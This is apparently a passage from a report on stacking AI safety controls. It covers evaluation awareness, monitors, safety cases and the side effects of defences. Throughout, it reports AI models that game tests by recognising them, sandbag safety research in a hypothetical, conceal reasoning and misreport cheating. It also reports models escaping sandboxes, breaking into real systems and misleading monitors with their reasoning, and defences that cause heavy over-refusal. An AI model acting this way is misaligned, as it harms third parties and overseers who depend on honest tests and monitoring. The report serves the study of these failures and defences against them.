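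Dung and Mai analyze only methods that shape the model itself, not external controls such as monitoring and safety tests. They consider external controls promising because they work so differently from those methods. But evidence from 2026 suggests that a single condition can defeat both the training and some of the external controls.

### When a model recognises a test

Developers use tests to judge whether preference training worked, to measure how much a monitor misses and to decide how strict a gate should be. If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, developers can be wrong about all three layers at once.

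Suppose a model cheats on 34% of tasks in real use but on only 7% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 90% of tests. The measured rate would be 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34%, or 9.7%, which is less than a third of the true rate. Running more tests would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias. The developer would also have fewer examples of cheating with which to evaluate the monitor, and those examples might not resemble the cheating that occurs in real use.

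*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the LessWrong writer peralice (2026), reports an experiment on cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Adding one line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but changing only one line isolates the effect of mentioning a test. Fable 5.2 might have suspected a test even without the line, in which case the experiment understates the effect of that suspicion.

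Anthropic used tools that read activations to look for test recognition in Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge model concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figures for three other recent models were between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

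The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had warned of this in May 2026. *Loss of Oversight*, by its researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), drew on interviews with 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways in which oversight of AI could degrade. It reported that *evaluation gaming*, its term for recognising a test and adjusting to it, was already threatening the validity of some audits. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that existing techniques largely work on today's systems, but that the pressures on them could compound. It also says some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track the properties that oversight depends on.

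By December, the institute had measurements showing that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model did not necessarily act on that possibility, but when it considers it this often, the test results are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

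The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives more of the December figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student up to about 40 minutes, compared with a previous limit of about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A monitor that reads reasoning may therefore have less to read even when nobody has trained the model to hide anything.

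Another test asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs, assuming it made an attempt in all the remaining runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Refusal helped most, but the 64% may overstate how often the model would refuse in real use, because a model may refuse more often when it suspects a test.

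Fixed rules in ordinary software are much less affected when a model recognizes a test, because they block the same action whatever the model suspects. Monitoring real use would also help, since it does not require a convincing test. Developers can repeat a test with and without a cue, as peralice did, to learn how sensitive the model is to it. Tools that read activations can detect suspicion that a model never expresses, but in its May report AISI judged such methods too immature to make up for losses elsewhere.

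### When several layers accept the same false premise

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The exercises also ran without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, which is standard practice because those classifiers would block the exercises too.

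In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its reasoning throughout the incident generally described its environment as a simulation. Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and they classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged that the systems were real for only about 1% of its actions.

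Anthropic then tested which of its other layers would have caught three of the incidents. One involved Mythos 5, another an unreleased research model, and the third Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The *offline monitor* is a language model that reviews records after the event.

| Layer | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
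| Cyberattack classifiers | Would block | Would block | Would block |
| Claude Code gate, share of actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | Missed (about 1% of actions flagged) | Caught (about 50% flagged) | Caught |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | About 50% flagged | No figure given | Probably missed |

Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half the actions. The monitor did better with the reasoning when checking the research model, because that model's actions looked like an ordinary exercise and the model acknowledged the harm only in its reasoning. On these three records, a developer who ran the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigated a flag from either version would have caught every incident, but would also have had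 more false alarms.

The Claude Code gate does not read the assistant's explanations, so Mythos 5's account of events could not influence it. But it still let through 93% of the research model's actions. Anthropic thinks this may be because its instructions were not to block the intended activities of a hacking exercise.

The premise also misled people. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model said it believed. Further experiments weakened that explanation. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, clearer signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the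 public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route.

Opus 4.7's false premise was about permission, as it correctly identified the company as real but treated it as covered by the exercise. Evidence that the company was real made no difference to how often the model engaged with the company's system. A notice forbidding access cut that rate from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

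Network isolation would have prevented all four incidents, regardless of what anyone believed. A program that tried to reach an outside address before each exercise could have exposed the error. Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors, built to stop sandbox escapes, reliably catch this behaviour.

Isolation does not help when testers deliberately give the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate evaluation in which AISI had done this. Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it then tightened control of internet access, added monitoring during each run and reconsidered how it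 designs the evaluations.

Preference training also failed in these incidents, and better training might have helped. Anthropic had removed from Mythos 5's training some exercises that teach a model to accept failure, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers the removal a mistake. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

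This improvement is hard to interpret because the models can recognize tests. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this test, that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being evaluated. If awareness is the main reason, the improvement could disappear when a model misjudges what is real, which is what caused the original incidents.

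### When training strengthens what monitors miss

Training can strengthen bad habits. In its September assessment, Anthropic describes a simulated hacking exercise that a model could not complete honestly, because the only way to get the answer was to attack a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. None of the eight production models tested attacked it. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encouraged cheating attacked it in 38% of runs.

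Ordinary training could unintentionally reward such habits if tasks are badly built or chains of thought are accidentally graded. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence and found no single cause. Milder forms appeared in about 2% to 4% of recent models' training episodes, but the rate did not rise during training. More exercises in respecting limits did help, and would have left less misbehavior for the offline monitor to miss. A version of Mythos 5 trained with more of them averaged about 2.8 on a severity scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

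A habit that involves no forbidden action would be harder to detect. Suppose a model objects to some safety research and quietly does worse work on it, completing 10% of the graded items when it would complete 15% of similar items described another way. A gate would not help, because it can't force the model to do good work. A monitor that judges one run at a time may flag suspicious moments, but it can't measure the drop in performance, because that requires comparing results on the two kinds of items. To detect a difference between 10% and 15% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 680 independent graded items of each kind.

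Regular comparisons on matched tasks would therefore be a useful addition to a stack of controls, particularly if they included an older model without the gap as a reference. However, a model that recognised the comparison could defeat it by performing equally on both sets of tasks.

Training could also make the failure visible by teaching the model to refuse openly when it objects to a task. Researchers would lose the model's help on that task, but they would know it. Hidden underperformance would be more damaging because safety research produces the monitors and tests that other layers need, so poor research could weaken several future safeguards.

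Asking a model what it did does not reliably uncover bad habits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute examined sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The models did not reliably admit the cheating when asked, and they called it wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their reasoning either, so self-reports and chains of thought failed on the same behaviour. In one evaluation that a mistake had made impossible to solve, a model tried to reach the institute's own testing systems from an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert, and the systems' secure design kept the model out.

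### When agents can see one another's attempts

Dung and Mai's table includes collusion, but agents could also undermine a stack without coordinating, by copying what others have tried. AISI's summary of its May report lists four parts of a system that overseers can watch: activations, reasoning, actions and communication between agents. Anthropic's simulated attack on Hugging Face included a message board where other agents had left notes on how to carry out the attack. The production models still did not attack, and the 38% rate for the version trained to cheat doesn't show how much the notes contributed.

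If agents did copy one another, a gate whose decisions other agents can see might block the first attempt to cheat, but those agents could still copy the attempt. The preference training that had kept them honest when they acted alone could then fail in many of them at once.

The gate would also face far more attempts. Suppose a company has 250 agents, of which 2% cheat when they work alone and 40% cheat once they have seen others do it. If each cheating agent makes one attempt, the gate faces five attempts in the first case and 100 in the second. If in both cases the gate has a 1% chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises from about 5% to about 63%.

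Developers could also restrict communication between agents. Software could hide a blocked attempt from the other agents on the team, or stop an agent that has cheated from sending messages until somebody has reviewed its work. Developers would have to test whether this works, and it would slow legitimate cooperation. They would also have to test the agents as a group, because agents that rarely cheat alone would pass an individual test.

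## Arguing that a stack is safe, and keeping the argument valid

Before a company lets its coding assistant delete files, someone has to decide whether the stack is good enough. Miss rates and proofs each answer only part of that question. In other safety-critical industries, developers combine such evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists the components of a safety case as scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

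*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard and describes two kinds. In an *inability* case, the developer argues that the model can't do the harm, and in a *control* case, that safeguards prevent it. A coding assistant can delete a folder, so its developer needs a control case.

### A published example

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) imagine a developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The safety case's top claim is that the assistant adds less than a threshold T to the expected harm. This claim requires a definition of harm. For example, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI defines systemic risk by single incidents that could foreseeably cause more than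 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

Three claims support the top one. The first is that the assistant can raise the risk through only one known route. The second is that the risk through that route stays below T if the safeguards stay on and the company follows its procedures. The third is that the safeguards will stay on and keep working.

Most of the evidence comes from a *red team*, people whom the developer pays to get harmful requests answered despite the safeguards, and the developer records how long each tester takes. The testers face refusal training and the input and output classifiers together, so the developer doesn't have to estimate how often these safeguards miss the same requests. Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because constant bans would slow the testers and make the results erratic. The main team learns when it would have lost an account, and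 the developer adds the time a second team needed to get a new one.

A formula turns this time into risk:

R = a D ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance that t days of work succeed. Safeguards increase the number of days needed to reach a given chance of success. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the work takes 20 days with an unprotected assistant. If getting past the safeguards adds 40 days, the same chance of success takes 60. If half of attackers would work for 20 days but only a tenth would work for 60, a fifth as many work long enough to reach that chance. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

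The case also covers sudden failure of the safeguards. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, risk took three months to cross the threshold after the safeguards stopped working, so the promised one-month response was fast enough. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits slow harms and that the inputs are highly uncertain.

Writing the argument out makes its weak points easier to find. In the test, the developer patches the safeguards after every three successful requests as well as every 24 hours, but patches the released system only every 24 hours. Clymer and colleagues call this conservative because experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, but if the experts are wrong, the test overstates the protection.

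Another claim is that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. This is based partly on evidence that language models seemed unable to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That view was reasonable in 2025, but later findings on test recognition have weakened it. In the misuse case, the claim has further support, because a model with bad aims would be unlikely to want to help these particular novices. A coding assistant's developer can't use that argument, because a model with its own aims might well want to delete a log.

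### A case for the coding assistant

Suppose the company will accept less than one expected loss of another team's folder per year. Its case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant proposes at most 200 dangerous deletions a year | Logs of all proposed commands, including blocked ones, with a margin |
| Every command passes through the gate | Review of the sandbox's code, and attempts to run commands that avoid the gate |
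| The monitors and gate together let through less than 0.5% of dangerous deletions | A test of the whole stack on about 600 independent cases, with no misses |
| The test cases resemble real ones | Comparison with past incidents, plus separate tests with planted text |
| The stack in use is the stack that the company tested | A record of every component's version and settings |

Together, the first and third claims imply fewer than 200 × 0.005 = 1 expected loss. About 600 independent cases without a miss are enough to support the third claim with 95% confidence.

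The whole-stack test doesn't assume that the layers are independent, but it covers only one configuration on one set of cases. The company still needs the layers' contracts to explain why the result should continue to hold and to identify the changes that would invalidate it. If the gate's contract assumes an accurate list of project folders, for instance, the company needs evidence that somebody keeps the list up to date.

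The one-month response in the misuse example would be too slow here, since a deletion takes a second. Evidence about monitors that raise an alarm afterwards can support a claim about recovery, but the claim about prevention has to rest on layers that act before the deletion.

### How OpenAI reviews its models

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" but concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

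OpenAI's November account of managing frontier risk describes the reviews now in place. A model and its safeguards must pass one before moving to the next of three stages, which an article on a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises as follows:

| Stage | Use | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
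| Internal use | Employees' real work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI does not yet trust alignment (getting the model itself to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm on its own during research, so the safety argument at that stage relies mainly on isolating the model. Once employees use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so the evidence about isolation no longer applies.

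OpenAI therefore collects new evidence before that step. It tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can read it, partly by replaying records of work in its coding tool, Codex. It also installs the misuse classifiers in the configuration the public will get, so experience from internal use should be more relevant to the release. Before a release, staff review the alerts from internal use, and outside parties test the most capable models.

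A review is only useful if it can stop a release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards, and that the company accepts slower releases in exchange for stronger evidence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board check these decisions. Outsiders have to rely on third-party tests and the results OpenAI publishes.

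### Does another layer strengthen the argument?

Supporters of many layers point out that any safety argument may contain a mistake. Suppose an argument puts the chance of failure at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the system fails 10% of the time. The real chance of failure is then about 0.1%, a thousand times the stated figure. Further work on the same argument may reduce the 1% only slowly, while a second layer that stops 90% of the remaining failures would immediately cut the total to about 0.01%. Even a layer that can't stop an attacker may delay the attack or raise an alarm.

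An incident at OpenAI supports this view. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The training environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, a monitor detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the work two and a half hours later. The monitor revealed that the argument for the environment's isolation was wrong. OpenAI has since built a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time people take to decide.

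The opposing view is that layers do not fail independently against a capable adversary, because someone who can get past one weak layer can often get past several that share its weaknesses. If attackers can also tell which layer stopped them, the effort may add up across layers instead of multiplying. Three layers that each take 100 attempts would then take 300 attempts in total, compared with a million if the attacker had to beat all three at once by luck. Each new layer also adds code, permissions and connections that a reviewer must understand. For example, a reviewer can check a rule in the only program that can send mail more easily than an argument about how five classifiers interact.

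OpenAI's July incident supports this side. During a cybersecurity evaluation, the company's models escaped an environment that was meant to be isolated and broke into systems at Hugging Face. The environments shared an internal service that supplied software components. The models used it to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart and to reach the internet, so one shared service undermined two separate barriers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a response that included removing potentially vulnerable shared services and adding controls so that one compromise would not be enough.

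A simple inequality shows what the two sides disagree about. Let f be the chance that the existing argument is wrong and harm follows. A new layer lets through a share m of that harm, but its complexity raises f to f′. The chance of harm changes from f to m f′, so the layer helps only if:

m f′ < f

Suppose adding a classifier raises the chance of an error getting past the other layers from 1% to 2%. If the classifier misses 10% of the honest mistakes that reach it, the chance of harm falls from 1% to 0.2%. If an attacker can get past it 95% of the time, the chance of harm rises to 1.9%, and the company would have been safer without it.

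Developers can estimate m by testing the new layer on cases that defeat the existing stack. They mostly have to judge the change in f, which depends on what the new layer can alter. A monitor that only reads a copy of the activity record, on a separate machine, can hardly damage the other layers. Another round of training or a steering vector can change the inputs to several other layers, so adding one needs a stronger case.

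Several different layers usually work better against honest mistakes that nobody can define precisely. A single strong barrier is better when ordinary software can rule out the harm, and it should come first against a capable attacker. For example, storage software could keep every deleted folder for 30 days and give the assistant no way to erase the copies. That would probably protect the other team better than three more classifiers, and the safety argument would not depend on the assistant's intentions. Monitors could still watch for attempts to tamper with the storage.

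### What added defences cost

A layer can pass that test and still make the product too slow or too unhelpful. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured the side effects of 11 defences against misuse on six small open models. They tested each defence by itself. These are some of the results for Mistral-7B:

| Defence | Unsafe requests accepted | Ordinary requests refused | Harmless but sensitive-sounding requests refused | School maths accuracy | Health question accuracy |
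|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 55% | 42% |
| PPL: blocks improbable text | 27.5% | 43.3% | 11.6% | 55% | 42% |
| Llama Guard: a second model checks the answer | 25.5% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 55% | 14% |
| SmoothLLM: answers several altered prompts | 27.5% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 44% | 41% |
| Self-Defend: the model examines the request first | 1.0% | 67.7% | 80.8% | 1% | 10% |

The refusal columns count only full refusals. Self-Defend stopped nearly all the unsafe requests but made this model almost useless. The loss of usefulness depended heavily on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, Self-Defend cut the share of unsafe requests accepted from 7.5% to 1.5% and refused only 4.4% of ordinary requests. It left mathematics accuracy at 81%, but accuracy on health questions fell from 53% to 14%.

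Llama Guard does not change how the model reasons, so its effect on health questions probably comes from withheld answers or from the way the test handled them. A developer who tested the model only on mathematics would have missed this effect.

Zhang and colleagues recommend rule-based filters such as PPL as a default for general-purpose assistants, because they preserve accuracy and add little computation. But in their own tests, PPL refused between 42.9% and 44.9% of ordinary requests on all six models, which is a strong reason not to follow that advice without further tests. PPL also had little effect on unsafe requests, but this comparison is unfair to it because those requests were plainly worded, while PPL and SmoothLLM target specially constructed attack text.

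SmoothLLM increased both delay and energy use on the Llama model to more than five times their original levels. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors, with wide variation between tasks. The order of layers affects the total overhead. If a defence runs the model five times and a monitor adds 20% to each run, the total is six times the original computation. Monitoring only the final run would reduce this to 5.2 times, but would leave the other four runs unmonitored.

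We can't predict a stack's overall drawbacks by adding up these figures. The seven-safeguard experiment showed that a stack can refuse harmless requests that none of its layers refuses alone.

### Which evidence expires after a change

A safety case describes a particular system, and companies keep changing theirs. Clymer and colleagues' case requires that the tested safeguards be at least no stronger than the deployed ones, and that the model behave in use as it did in the test. Almost any update puts one of these claims in doubt. For the coding assistant, the effects would be roughly these:

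| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| **New fine-tuning**, to improve its programming | How often it proposes dangerous deletions; the probe's threshold and miss rate; tests of whether its reasoning reveals its plans; the whole-stack result | Proof that the gate fails closed; the gate's results on a fixed list of commands |
| **New decoding setting**, such as a steering vector for shorter replies | How often it proposes dangerous deletions or refuses requests; the probe's threshold, if steering acts at or before the layer it reads; the whole-stack result | The mail server's rule; the gate's results on a fixed list of commands |
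| **New judge version** in the gate | The gate's miss and false-refusal rates; its overlap with the monitors; the whole-stack result | Fixed rules that apply before the judge; the probe's results on stored prompts |
| **New tool**, such as a calendar that can send invitations | The claim that the assistant has no other way to send text outside the company; the list of possible harms; the whole-stack result | Tests of the old tools, for sessions in which the new one is off |
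| **Changed rule**, such as a wider list of folders it may edit | Tests or proofs of the old policy; false-refusal rates; the whole-stack result | Proof that the gate fails closed, if its code is the same |

The whole-stack result no longer holds after any change in the table, but the company doesn't have to start again each time. After a change of judge, it can run the stored commands through the new judge and compare the verdicts. After fine-tuning, it has to give the assistant new tasks, because the assistant may propose commands that aren't in the stored list. The calendar change is the easiest to overlook because the mail rule is unchanged and still passes every test, but an invitation can carry the same confidential text to the same stranger.

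Test cases also become less informative when they are reused. If engineers fix each miss and then rerun the same 600 cases, a perfect score shows mainly that they fixed those cases. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues limits this problem by not training on the red team's requests, except through the routine patches. The coding company could keep some cases hidden from the engineers and replace them regularly.

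Some systems change too often for a full review each time. In the misuse example, the developer updates the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours, so a test result for one exact version would be valid for only a day. The safety case therefore relies partly on a process in which the red team keeps working after release, and the developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk crosses the threshold. This is reasonable for small patches when the harm takes weeks to carry out. If a change could let the assistant destroy a folder in its first session, the company should finish the tests before releasing it. Until then, it can remove the delete command and let the assistant move old test data to an archive instead.
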